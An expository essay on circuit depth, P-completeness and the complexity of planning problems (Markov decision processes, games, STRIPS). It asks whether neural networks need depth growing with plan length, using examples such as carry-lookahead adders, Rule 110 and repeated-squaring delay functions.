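# Inherently sequential problems and the circuit depth cost of multi-step planning

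## Circuits, depth and the question about planning

Some computations go much faster when many processors share the work. A thousand clerks can count a thousand ballot boxes in the time one clerk takes to count one. Other computations seem to need to run in sequence, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Planning looks sequential. An agent that wants to be in Lisbon on Friday must board a plane on Thursday, so it must reach the airport by noon, so it must order a taxi at ten, so it should find its phone now. The reasoning runs from the goal back to the next action through k intermediate steps, where k is the horizon of the plan. If each of these takes one step of thought, the whole plan takes k. Does a network need more layers to plan this way as k grows, or can a wider network do it in the same few layers?

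People ask this about trained neural networks because some arguments about which policies training finds treat depth as a disadvantage. A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. If reasoning back from a distant goal takes many layers, training may more easily find policies that don't reason this way. Depth also matters for how much a language model can plan without writing out its reasoning. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) expect a network of limited depth to have difficulty doing much planning within one forward pass, a single run from the input to the next output token.

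### Size and depth

Complexity theorists use circuits to state the question precisely. A circuit is a fixed, loop-free network of simple gates that computes an output from input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input.

The following circuit outputs 1 when at least two of its three input bits, a, b and c, are 1. An AND gate and an OR gate both read a and b. A second AND gate reads c and the output of that OR gate. A final OR gate reads the outputs of the two AND gates and gives the answer. The circuit has four gates, so its size is 4. The longest path from an input to the output passes through three gates (OR, AND, OR), so the circuit's depth is 3. At most two wires enter any gate, so the fan-in is 2.

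If each gate has its own processor, the two gates that read a and b can work at the same time, and the answer is ready after three ticks of the clock. Depth therefore measures the time a computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware. A single processor would have to work through the gates one by one, in four ticks, so size measures total work. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others. They call problems like the stack "wide" and those like the hard puzzle "deep".

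However, solving a problem step by step does not prove that it has to be solved that way. Someone who adds eight numbers from left to right makes seven additions, and each has to wait for the one before it. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the remaining two also takes seven additions, but only three levels, because the additions within a level can be done at the same time. For 1,024 numbers, adding from left to right takes 1,023 levels and adding in pairs takes 10, with the same total work. The chain from Lisbon back to the phone might be like a hard Sudoku or like the left-to-right sum, and we can't tell which by intuition alone.

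In general, adding n terms takes about log₂ n levels when each gate has two inputs. The number of inputs that can influence a gate at most doubles with each level. Aaronson (2017) points out in *P ?= NP*, a survey of complexity theory, that log₂ n is therefore the smallest depth at which an output can depend on all n inputs. If a gate may take any number of inputs, which theorists call unbounded fan-in, then a gate that adds n numbers at once can compute the sum in one level.

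The depth of a neural network depends on which gates are allowed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Their gates combine two numbers or apply one simple function to a number. The first hidden layer needs two levels of gates, one for multiplication and one for the activation function. The second needs four, because each neuron must also add four products, which takes two levels. The output needs three. An engineer would say this network has three layers, but its depth is nine with fan-in-two gates. If each gate computed a whole neuron, the depth would be three.

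### Families of circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so to study a problem in general, theorists use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. The family is uniform if a simple algorithm can write down the circuit for any n. In a non-uniform family, the circuits may have nothing in common, and each may store information that was hard to find.

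A non-uniform circuit family can even solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, one such problem is to decide, given a string of n zeros, whether program n ever halts. As Aaronson notes, a non-uniform family solves this with trivial circuits, because the nth circuit only has to store one bit, the correct answer. The definition does not require a method for finding that bit.

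Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, compares learned weights to the stored information in a non-uniform circuit, because a long training process works them out in advance and the finished network simply uses them. Fortnow had thought of non-uniformity mostly as a technicality, but the success of neural networks changed his mind. The comparison is loose. One reader objected in the comments that training produces a single large store of knowledge for inputs of many lengths, rather than separate advice for each length. The comparison still matters for planning, because a network whose weights already hold the result of a long calculation need not repeat that calculation when it acts.

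Asymptotic results about circuit families do not, by themselves, imply anything about one fixed network. Any single circuit, however deep, belongs to some family of constant depth, because the family can use that circuit at its own input length and circuits that always output 0 at every other length. Constant depth can also mean a hundred layers as well as two. For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so a hundred layers are more than enough for a computation of depth log₂ n. They would be too few only for inputs longer than 2^100 bits. In the discussion under the Computational Complexity post, Fortnow concedes that asymptotics are hard to match with real networks, where "shallow" still means hundreds of layers.

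Aaronson defends asymptotics on the grounds that the number of steps at a particular input size depends on the machine and the encoding of the problem, while the rate of growth stays the same when the technology changes. He grants that an exponential running time of 1.0000001^n is faster than the polynomial n^1000 at any practical size. (At n = 1,000,000 the exponential is about 1.1, and the polynomial is a 1 followed by six thousand zeros.) But such running times are rare among the problems people care about. For a network with a fixed number of layers, a depth result is most useful for predicting what goes wrong as inputs get longer. It doesn't show at what length the problems start, because that depends on constants that complexity classes leave out.

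### From AC0 to P

The table lists five classes of problems that will serve as reference points. Each class contains the one above it. All the circuits have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with unbounded fan-in | Adding two n-bit integers |
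| TC0 | Constant depth; majority gates as well | Multiplying two n-bit integers |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; fan-in two | Evaluating a logical formula for given values of its variables |
| NC | Depth up to a fixed power of log n; fan-in two | Deciding whether a path leads from one node of a graph to another |
| P | Any algorithm with a polynomial number of steps | Computing the output of a given circuit on a given input |

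TC0 is the usual rough model of a neural network with a fixed number of layers, because a neuron resembles a majority gate with weighted inputs. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a small fan-in-two circuit of logarithmic depth can compute majority, and stacking a constant number of these circuits keeps the depth logarithmic. NC lies inside P only if the circuit families are uniform, so that an algorithm can write down the right circuit and evaluate its gates one at a time. Without uniformity, NC would include the halting example, which has tiny circuits but cannot be solved by any algorithm.

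The examples for NC1 and P look almost alike, but they differ in whether intermediate results can be reused. A formula is a circuit in which each gate passes its output to only one other gate, so a formula that needs an intermediate result twice must compute it twice. Aaronson cites a theorem of Spira that any formula of size S has an equivalent of depth proportional to log S, with only a polynomial increase in size. Even a formula that is one long chain of operations can therefore be made shallow. No comparable result is known for general circuits, which can reuse intermediate results.

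The path problem is a simple planning problem in which nodes are states and edges are actions. It is in NC no matter how many steps the path has.

This section treats only one inclusion in the table as proven to be strict, that of AC0 in TC0. Ajtai, and separately Furst, Saxe and Sipser, proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), which TC0 circuits can compute. Liu and colleagues report that the inclusions from TC0 up to P are widely believed to be strict too, but this has not been proven. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), even the November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, provides no technique for separating traditional classes like these. This matters for planning because, if NC equalled P, every planning problem in P would have polynomial-size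 circuits whose depth is only a power of log n, however sequential the problem looked.

### The lookup table

Flattening a circuit means replacing it with a shallower one that computes the same function, usually with more gates. One crude method always works. It uses one AND gate for each input pattern on which the function equals 1. Each AND gate takes every input bit or its negation, chosen so that the gate outputs 1 only on its pattern, and a single OR gate combines the results. This gives a lookup table of depth two, not counting NOT gates. (Aaronson counts them as a level and gets three.) For the function that equals 1 when at least two of three bits are 1, the table needs four AND gates and an OR gate, one gate more than the circuit above.

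A table for a function of n bits may need as many as 2^n entries. For n = 20 this is 1,048,576, which a modern computer can easily store. For n = 100 it is about 1.27 × 10^30, roughly a billion billion times the number of weights in a trillion-weight network. A circuit can be much smaller than the table, as parity shows. A tree of small fan-in-two circuits, each comparing two bits, computes the parity of 20 bits with 95 gates in 15 levels, including NOT gates. The table for the same function has 524,288 entries, because half of all 20-bit patterns contain an odd number of 1s.

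Limiting gates to fan-in two makes the table deeper, though not by much. Each AND over n bits becomes a tree of about log₂ n levels, and the OR over 2^n entries becomes a tree of n levels. For n = 100 that makes 107 levels, so any function of 100 bits can be computed at that depth if the number of gates is unlimited.

Planning functions can also be computed this way. The input bits describe the present situation and the goal, and the output is the next action, with one table for each output bit. All the sequential work is done beforehand, when someone solves every case and stores the first action of each plan in the tables. The circuit then returns the right action in two levels, however long the plan is, so depth need not grow with k if size is unlimited.

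So the question is meaningful only when size is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit it by defining a neural network's depth as the least depth of any circuit that computes the same function with a size polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Liu and colleagues exclude exponentially wide networks as inefficient, and add that training so many weights would require exponentially large datasets. Neither condition excludes a lookup table for a 20-bit input, which is small enough to build and perhaps small enough to learn. A trained network could well contain many tables of that size.

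Capping circuit size makes it possible to state the question about planning precisely. Given a description of an environment, a current state, a goal and a horizon k, must every polynomial-size circuit that finds a correct first action have a depth that grows with k? The answer may depend on the gates, the exact cap and how much the circuit may store in advance. It also depends on how the environment is described. In an explicit environment, the input lists every state, so a shortest plan never has more steps than there are listed states. In a succinct environment, the input describes states by variables, and m yes-or-no variables give up to 2^m states. A plan over 100 such variables can run for 2^100 − 1 steps before it has to repeat a state, even though the input may fit on a page.

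## What it means for a problem to be inherently sequential

People may call a problem sequential because the usual method works one step at a time, because nobody has found a fast parallel method, or because no such method can exist. Only a proof that no such method exists would show that the problem needs a deep circuit. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, call a problem inherently sequential if it is in P but outside NC, so that it has no fast parallel algorithm. They add that they "know of no provably inherently sequential problem". Nobody has yet proven that NC and P differ, so the case that any particular problem is inherently sequential has to be indirect.

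### Addition without waiting for the carry

Children learn to do long addition from right to left because each column may need a carry from the column to its right. The binary sum 1011 + 0101 (11 + 5) is a worst case for this method. The rightmost column contains two 1s and produces a carry, and each of the other columns contains a single 1, so it passes the carry on. It seems that the carry out of the leftmost column can't be computed until all the others have been.

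A carry-lookahead adder avoids the wait. It first computes two bits, g and p, for every column at the same time. g is 1 if both digits are 1, which means the column generates a carry by itself. p is 1 if at least one digit is 1, which means the column would pass on a carry that reached it.

| | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 1 | Column 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
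| g (generates a carry) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p (passes a carry on) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit of the sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A carry leaves column 3 if some column generates it and every column further left passes it on:

carry out of column 3 = g₃ OR (p₃ AND g₂) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀)

The last term is 1, so the carry is 1 and the sum is 10000, or 16. The formula doesn't include any other carry, and the other carries have similar formulas, so the circuit can compute them all at once. If gates have unbounded fan-in, the g and p bits take one level, the ANDs take another and the ORs take a third, however long the numbers are. The digits of the sum then take a few more levels. However, the circuit needs extra gates. For n-bit numbers, the carries need n(n − 1)/2 AND gates, which is 6 for four-bit numbers and 2,016 for 64-bit numbers.

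Sorting also looks more sequential than it is. Greenlaw and colleagues describe a method in which many processors each sort part of a list and then merge the parts in pairs. Extra processors soon stop helping, because a single processor does the last merge and must go through all n items. Another method uses a separate processor to compare each pair of items. An addition tree then counts how many others each item exceeds, which gives the item's place in the sorted list. For 1,000 items, this takes a million processors, one round of comparisons and about ten levels of addition. Greenlaw and colleagues remark that fast parallel algorithms are often strikingly different from good sequential ones.

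### Reductions and P-completeness

Proving that a problem has no fast parallel algorithm requires ruling out every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. Theorists instead compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B translates each input of A into an input of B that has the same answer.

The standard reductions in this field use very little memory. Problem A is logspace reducible to problem B if a Turing machine can translate instances of A into equivalent instances of B using working memory proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a sequential computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time. With this little memory, it can keep a few counters and pointers into the input, but it can't store long intermediate results.

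Without such a limit, a translator with polynomial time could solve A itself and then output a fixed input of B that has the same answer, so the translation would tell us nothing about how hard B is. As far as anyone knows, a logspace translator can't do this for every problem in P. It is also easy to parallelize, since Borodin showed that circuits of polynomial size and depth proportional to (log n)² can do any logspace computation. So if B has a fast parallel algorithm, A has one too, which translates the input and then solves B.

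A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P is logspace reducible to it. No P-complete problem is in NC unless NC equals P.

Stephen Cook found the first P-complete problem in 1973, while studying how much memory polynomial-time computations need. Greenlaw and colleagues credit Leslie Goldschlager with linking P-completeness to parallel computing. They trace the popularity of the phrase "inherently sequential" to John Reif's 1985 paper *Depth-first Search is Inherently Sequential*. The claim in the title depends on NC and P being different, a condition the title omits.

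### The circuit value problem

In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that the circuit value problem is P-complete. The problem is to decide whether a given circuit outputs 1 for given input values. A sequential algorithm can do this easily by evaluating the gates in order.

To see why every problem in P reduces to this one, take any algorithm that finishes in t steps and write it as a Turing machine. In t steps the machine can reach at most t + 1 cells of its tape. Draw a grid with a column for each cell and a row for each moment in time. Each square records the symbol in that cell at that moment, whether the machine's head is there, and if so, the machine's internal state. The head moves at most one cell per step, so each square depends only on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbors. The same small circuit can compute any square from those three, so a grid filled with copies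 of it carries out the whole computation.

A computation of 1,000 steps becomes about a million copies in 1,000 rows. The translator only numbers the copies and connects their wires, which takes just a few counters. It leaves all of the original computation to whoever evaluates the circuit. A fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would therefore give a fast parallel version of every polynomial-time algorithm. Greenlaw and colleagues compare such a method to an interpreter for a programming language that could run any program in highly parallel form.

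The circuit in this proof has about as many levels as the computation has steps, but the function may not need a circuit that deep. If the algorithm adds two numbers by the school method, the grid also carries one digit at a time, while a lookahead adder computes the same sum in a few levels. The difficulty is finding a method that works for every circuit it is given.

Greenlaw and colleagues also show that the problem remains P-complete under tight restrictions, such as allowing no NOT gates in the circuit. It remains P-complete even if the circuit's wiring is the same for every problem in P, apart from its size. One can build such a circuit from the grid for a universal Turing machine, which reads another machine's program as part of its input. This version is closest to a neural network, whose connections are also fixed before it receives an input.

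### The evidence that NC and P differ

One kind of evidence that some problems are inherently sequential is that known methods speed up arbitrary computations very little. The best general method Greenlaw and colleagues report for fan-in-two circuits converts T sequential steps into about T/log T levels, using a number of gates exponential in T/log T. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would become 50,000 levels with roughly 2^50,000 gates. The only speedups they know of with polynomially many processors are by a constant factor.

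Much larger speedups are possible for restricted machines. A machine with only logarithmic memory has only polynomially many states it could be in halfway through a computation. A parallel computer can run the second half from all of them while it runs the first half, then keep the run that started from the correct state. With polynomial memory, there may be exponentially many halfway states, and this method fails.

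The most informative evidence comes from a game called pebbling. A theorem of Borodin's implies that if NC equalled P, an algorithm could evaluate any circuit of n gates with memory bounded by some fixed power of log n. The obvious algorithm stores the value of every gate, but discarding values and recomputing them later could save memory. In the game, a pebble on a gate means that its value is in memory. A player may remove a pebble at any time, but may place one on a gate only when all the gates that feed it have pebbles. Paul, Tarjan and Celoni proved that some circuits with n gates need on the order of n/log n pebbles. For a million gates, n/log₂ n is about 50,000, whereas (log₂ n)² is about 400.

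This result rules out a family of methods that, according to Greenlaw and colleagues, includes essentially every known algorithm for the circuit value problem. An algorithm could fall outside this family by storing combinations of several gates' values in one place, but nobody knew how to gain much from this. Greenlaw and colleagues call the evidence compelling but "ultimately inconclusive". The failure to find general speedups is weaker evidence than the pebbling theorem, because we would also see that failure if researchers had missed an idea.

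### Worst cases and partial speedups

A P-completeness proof concerns only the worst case. If NC and P differ, it implies that no fast parallel algorithm solves the problem on every input. Linear programming (finding the best solution under linear constraints) and maximum flow (finding how much a network can carry) are both P-complete, yet Greenlaw and colleagues report that restricted versions of both have fast parallel algorithms. Liu and colleagues similarly concede that, for the problems they call inherently serial, a parallel algorithm might handle most cases that occur in practice or give a good enough approximation.

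P-completeness also doesn't imply that a problem needs one layer per step. The definition rules out depth that is a power of log n, but depth can grow faster than any such power and still much more slowly than n. Suppose the input to the circuit value problem is a description of length m followed by m² meaningless symbols. The problem is still P-complete, because a logspace translator can add the padding. But the total input length n is now roughly m², and a circuit can find the answer in depth √n, up to logarithmic factors. Proving that a planning problem is P-complete therefore doesn't by itself show that depth must grow in proportion to the horizon k.

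### Rule 110 and Turing-completeness

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at the same time. Each cell is 0 or 1. A 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbor is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbors are 1, and all other cells stay the same. A single 1 in a row of 0s grows into 11, then 111, 1101 and 11111. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) explains how to choose a starting row that makes the automaton simulate any given Turing machine, which means that Rule 110 is Turing-complete.

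Liu and colleagues infer from Rule 110's Turing-completeness that computing a later row requires simulating every step in sequence. This doesn't follow, because Turing-completeness concerns what a system can eventually compute, with no limit on time. A computer that waits twice as long before each new step as it did before the last is still Turing-complete, since it eventually reaches every step, but it completes only about 20 steps in a million clock ticks. A circuit of depth proportional to log t can predict its state after t ticks.

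The original proof that Rule 110 is Turing-complete relied on a chain of simulations, one of which was exponentially slow. If imitating 100 steps of a Turing machine took something like 2^100 updates, then predicting the first million updates might have been easy. In *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006), Neary and Woods showed that the automaton can imitate Turing machines in polynomial time, which implies that predicting t updates of Rule 110 is P-complete. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives a bound of at most about t³ log t updates for t Turing machine steps.

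Neary and Woods (2011) state in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that, unless NC equals P, no machine with polynomially many processors can predict Rule 110 in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input length. The result also requires the input to give the number of updates, t, in unary, as a string of t marks. If t were written in ordinary digits, a short input could specify a number of updates exponential in its length, and the problem might not be in P.

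Even then, a circuit does not have to compute every intermediate row. After ten updates, a cell depends on only 21 cells of the starting row, so a table with 2^21 entries (about two million) can advance the cell ten updates at once. The table grows exponentially with the number of updates skipped, so a circuit of polynomial size can use this trick to reduce its depth by only a factor of about log n.

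Other automata with equally simple rules can be predicted many steps ahead without simulating every update. In Rule 90, each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. After 1,024 updates, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was 1 at the start, so a few gates can compute its value directly. Wolfram Science places the prediction of such "additive" automata in NC.

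### Repeated squaring and delay functions

Cryptographers have a practical use for computations that extra processors can't speed up. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. To solve their puzzle, the reader squares a number t times modulo N, the product of two secret primes, keeping only the remainder on division by N after each squaring. Having the reader search for a key would not work, because a thousand computers can search a thousand times as fast as one.

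With N = 77 and a starting value of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip almost all of this. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. By a theorem of Euler's, the powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so only the remainder of 1,024 on division by 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16. (With such a small N, anyone could also notice that the values repeat every four squarings. Rivest and colleagues expect large random primes to prevent this.)

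Rivest and colleagues write only that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential and that they know of no obvious way to parallelize it to any large degree. They don't prove that it is P-complete, so the evidence that NC and P differ doesn't directly support their claim. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) reports that later work proved that speeding up repeated squaring is as hard as factoring N for generic-ring algorithms, which use only basic arithmetic operations. Like the pebbling theorem, this result covers only one class of methods.

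The shortcut also shows that the number of squarings a circuit needs depends on what it has stored. Suppose N has 2,048 bits and the puzzle requires a trillion squarings. A circuit that contains the reduced exponent needs only about 2,000 squarings, plus some multiplications. Finding that exponent without the secret primes may take enormous work, but it has to be done only once.

Some newer functions turned out to be less sequential than their designers thought. A verifiable delay function should take a fixed time to compute, even on a highly parallel machine, but anyone should be able to check the result quickly. *MinRoot* (Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari, 2022) proposed one for the Ethereum blockchain, where it would have helped produce random numbers that no participant could manipulate. Each round of MinRoot takes a fifth root modulo a prime of about 254 bits. The standard method uses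 about 254 squarings in a row, and the function typically runs for about 2^40 rounds. The designers claimed that even 2^128 processors could not make it more than twice as fast.

The attack that Biryukov and colleagues describe works because the root of a product is the product of the roots. For example, modulo 23 the fifth root of 2 is 6 and the fifth root of 3 is 18, so the fifth root of 6 is 6 × 18 = 108, which reduces to 16. An attacker computes the roots of many small primes in advance. To find the root of a new number x, many processors multiply x by the fifth powers of different random numbers until one of the products splits into small primes. Multiplying the stored roots of those primes gives the root of the product, and dividing by that product's random number gives the root of x.

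Biryukov and colleagues estimate that a version with 2^29 processors (about 540 million) and a table of 2^40 entries takes 13 units of time per root instead of 256. With 2^25 processors, it takes 68. These figures leave out communication time between processors, and they say it is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine. A dedicated chip finishes an ordinary round in 230 nanoseconds, during which light travels only about 70 meters.

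Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues, in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, nevertheless accepted that the attack refutes the assumption that nobody can parallelize a round. They advised against using delay functions in Ethereum for the time being. A group of experts developed the attack in three days, though its basic idea goes back to a 1988 paper by Adleman and Kompella. The attack makes each round faster without skipping any of the 2^40 rounds. It also doesn't place root-finding in NC, because the number of processors it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the prime. The designers' claim concerned primes of about 254 bits, and a large table and many processors were enough to refute it at that length.

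## Which planning problems are inherently sequential

Cryptographers chose repeated squaring because it seems hard to parallelize. Ordinary planning problems aren't chosen for this property, and some are easy to parallelize. How well a planning problem parallelizes depends largely on whether the input lists every state or describes states by variables, and on whether chance or an opponent can affect the result.

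The table shows the main cases. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

| What the input describes | What the planner must find | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Every state; actions with certain results | A path to the goal, or the plan with the highest reward | In NC |
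| Every state; actions with random results | The policy with the highest expected reward | P-complete |
| Every state; an opponent who also moves | Whether the agent can force a win | P-complete |
| Variables and rules; a fixed policy | The result after k steps | P-complete |
| Variables and rules; a limit on plan length | A plan that reaches the goal | NP-complete |
| Variables and rules; no limit on plan length | A plan that reaches the goal | PSPACE-complete |

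A planning problem is hard to parallelize when outcomes depend on chance or an opponent's moves, or when there are too many states to list. The length of the plan alone doesn't make it hard to parallelize.

### Finding a path when every state is listed

In the simplest case, the input lists n states, the actions available in each state, the one state each action leads to, a start and a goal. This is the path problem on a directed graph. Greenlaw and colleagues credit Savitch with showing that it is complete for nondeterministic logarithmic space, a class inside NC. A machine that can guess needs very little memory to solve it, because it only has to store its current state and guess the next one.

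A parallel algorithm can find a path of a million steps in about 20 rounds by joining paths into ones twice as long in each round. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that very fast parallel algorithms can also find the plan with the highest total reward when the result of every action is certain.

However, the planner must be free to return any good path. Greenlaw and colleagues' catalog of P-complete problems includes reproducing the order in which depth-first search visits a graph's nodes when it tries the edges in a given order. A planner that had to return the exact route this algorithm finds might therefore face a much harder problem than one that only has to reach the goal.

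### Planning with chance

A Markov decision process adds chance to the list of states. The agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a random new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over k steps, and the policy may depend on how many steps remain.

*On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* describes the explicit form of the input as a table of probabilities and a table of costs. Each table has an entry for every combination of current state, action and next state, so a problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has ten million entries per table.

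The standard method, dynamic programming, works backward from the end. It first finds the best action and its value in every state when one step remains. It then uses those values to find the best actions when two steps remain, and so on. A circuit can process all the states at once, but each round needs the values from the round before, so a horizon of k takes k rounds.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy is P-complete for finite horizons, for infinite horizons where later rewards count for less, and for infinite horizons where the agent minimizes its average cost. So unless NC equals P, no parallel method can always replace the k rounds with a number of levels bounded by a power of log n.

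A short reduction from the circuit value problem shows where the hardness comes from in the finite case. It starts with a circuit that has only AND and OR gates, since evaluating these circuits is already P-complete, and turns it into a decision process:

1. Create one state for each gate and one for each input bit. The agent starts in the state for the output gate.
2. In the state for an OR gate, give the agent two actions. Each leads with certainty to the state for one of the gate's two inputs.
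3. In the state for an AND gate, give the agent only one action. It leads to each of the gate's two inputs with probability 1/2.
4. In the state for an input bit, pay 1 if the bit is 1 and 0 if it is 0. Then the process ends.

For example, suppose the circuit is (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The agent starts at the AND gate. Half the time it moves to the OR gate, where it chooses x₁ and earns 1. Otherwise it moves to x₃ and earns the value of that bit. Its expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × x₃, which is 1 if x₃ = 1 and 1/2 if x₃ = 0.

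The best expected reward from any gate's state, called its value, is 1 if the gate outputs 1 and less than 1 if it outputs 0. The value of an OR state is the larger of its two inputs' values, so it is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The value of an AND state is the average of its two inputs' values, so it is 1 only if both are 1. Computing the starting state's value therefore determines the circuit's output. The translation handles each gate separately, so it needs very little memory.

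The reduction also works if the planner only has to name the first action. If the circuit outputs 0, its value is at most 1 − 2^−g, where g is the number of AND gates, because each AND gate can at most halve the distance to 1. Add a new starting state in which the agent can either enter the circuit or take a bet that gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − 2^−(g + 1). Entering the circuit is the better choice exactly when the circuit outputs 1. In the example, g is 1, so the probability of winning the bet is 3/4. The circuit's value is 1 if x₃ = 1, so the agent should enter, and 1/2 if x₃ = 0, so the agent should take the bet.

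But the bet can be very close, because a false circuit with 20 AND gates in a row may have a value only about one part in a million below 1. An agent that ignored such small differences would lose almost nothing, so this reduction doesn't show that good approximate planning is hard to parallelize. Discounting makes approximation easier still. If each reward counts for 10% less than one a step earlier, everything after the first 44 steps makes up less than 1% of the largest possible total, so 44 rounds of dynamic programming are enough for a close estimate, however long the process continues.

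### Why chance blocks the shortcut

When actions have no random effects, a planner can split a k-step plan in half. For the first half, it makes a table that lists, for each pair of states, the highest reward the agent can collect going from one to the other in k/2 steps. It makes a similar table for the second half and combines the two by trying every possible midpoint state.

When actions have random results, the agent can only choose a lottery over midpoints. The best lottery depends on how much each midpoint is worth in the second half, so a summary of the first half may need to include every lottery the agent could choose. Suppose each state offers two actions and each action has two equally likely results. If the paths never meet again, the agent can choose among 2 lotteries after one step, 8 after two, 128 after three and 32,768 after four.

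Chance causes this trouble only when the agent also has choices. Under a fixed policy, each starting state gives a single probability distribution over later states, so a table with one probability for each pair of states is enough. A circuit can combine two of these tables by matrix multiplication. So if the input lists every state, predicting the results of a fixed policy is easy to parallelize, even over a long horizon.

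*Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) covers both evaluating a given policy and deciding whether a good enough one exists. It reports that the complexity of these problems ranges from highly parallelizable classes to exponential space, depending on the type of policy and how the input represents the process.

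The complexity also depends on how the input states the horizon. As with Rule 110, the P-completeness result for finite horizons doesn't cover inputs that give the number of steps in binary. Pérez and Shirmohammadi report that computing an optimal policy for such inputs is EXPTIME-complete, which implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. In a problem without chance, by contrast, doubling the number of steps covered 40 times would reach a trillion. Near-optimal control takes much less computation than exact control. *Solving H Horizon Stationary Markov Decision Problems in Time Proportional to log H* gives a method whose running time grows only with the logarithm of the horizon and of the accuracy required.

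### Planning against an opponent

An opponent can replace the coin flips. Greenlaw and colleagues describe this as the alternating graph accessibility problem. The input is a directed graph with a start and a target, in which every node is either existential or universal. Success at an existential node requires at least one edge that leads to success, while success at a universal node requires that every edge does. We can think of the agent as moving at the existential nodes and the opponent as moving at the universal ones.

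The problem is P-complete by almost the same reduction. OR gates become existential nodes and AND gates become universal nodes. In the example with x₃ = 0, the opponent moves to x₃, so the agent gets 0 where the coin would have given it an average of 1/2. The value of the game is always exactly 0 or 1, so even a rough estimate is enough to determine the circuit's output. If all the nodes are existential, there is no opponent and the problem is again to find a path.

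Some simple pursuit games are equally hard. In one that Greenlaw and colleagues attribute to Chandra and Stockmeyer, a cat and a mouse take turns moving along the edges of a directed graph. The mouse wins if it reaches a goal node, which the cat may not enter, without being caught. Deciding whether the mouse can force a win is P-complete, even though a computer can easily list every state of the game. A graph with 100 nodes has only 20,000 combinations of the two animals' positions and whose turn it is.

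The length of a game does matter when there is an opponent. Chandra and Tompa showed this with two board games, Longcake and Shortcake. Two players share a token on a rectangular board of 0s and 1s. One player moves it horizontally and the other vertically, always to a square marked 1. After a horizontal move, the players cut away the columns on one side of the token, and after a vertical move, they cut away the rows on one side. They discard the smaller piece in Longcake and the larger piece in Shortcake. The first player who can't move loses.

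Deciding who wins Longcake is P-complete. The same question for Shortcake is complete for AC1, a class inside NC whose circuits have unbounded fan-in and depth proportional to log n. Each Shortcake move removes about half of the remaining columns or rows, so a game on a 1,024-by-1,024 board ends within about 20 moves, while a Longcake game on the same board can last about 2,000. A circuit can work backward through 20 moves in 20 rounds, as dynamic programming would.

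In listed environments, planning is easy to parallelize if the horizon is short or there is no branching. The hard cases combine branching with a long horizon.

### When there are too many states to list

Most realistic environments have too many states to list. A building with 50 doors, each open or closed, has about a million billion possible states, but 100 actions are enough to describe how to open and close the doors. STRIPS, a planning language from early robotics research, describes environments this way. A state is the set of facts currently true. Each action has a list of preconditions, a list of facts it makes true, and a list of facts it makes false. The input contains the facts, the actions, the starting state and the goal.

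Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. In the hardness proof, facts record the contents of a Turing machine's tape and actions carry out the machine's steps, so a plan that reaches the goal exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A machine with a polynomial amount of tape can run for exponentially many steps before it stops, so the plan may be exponentially long.

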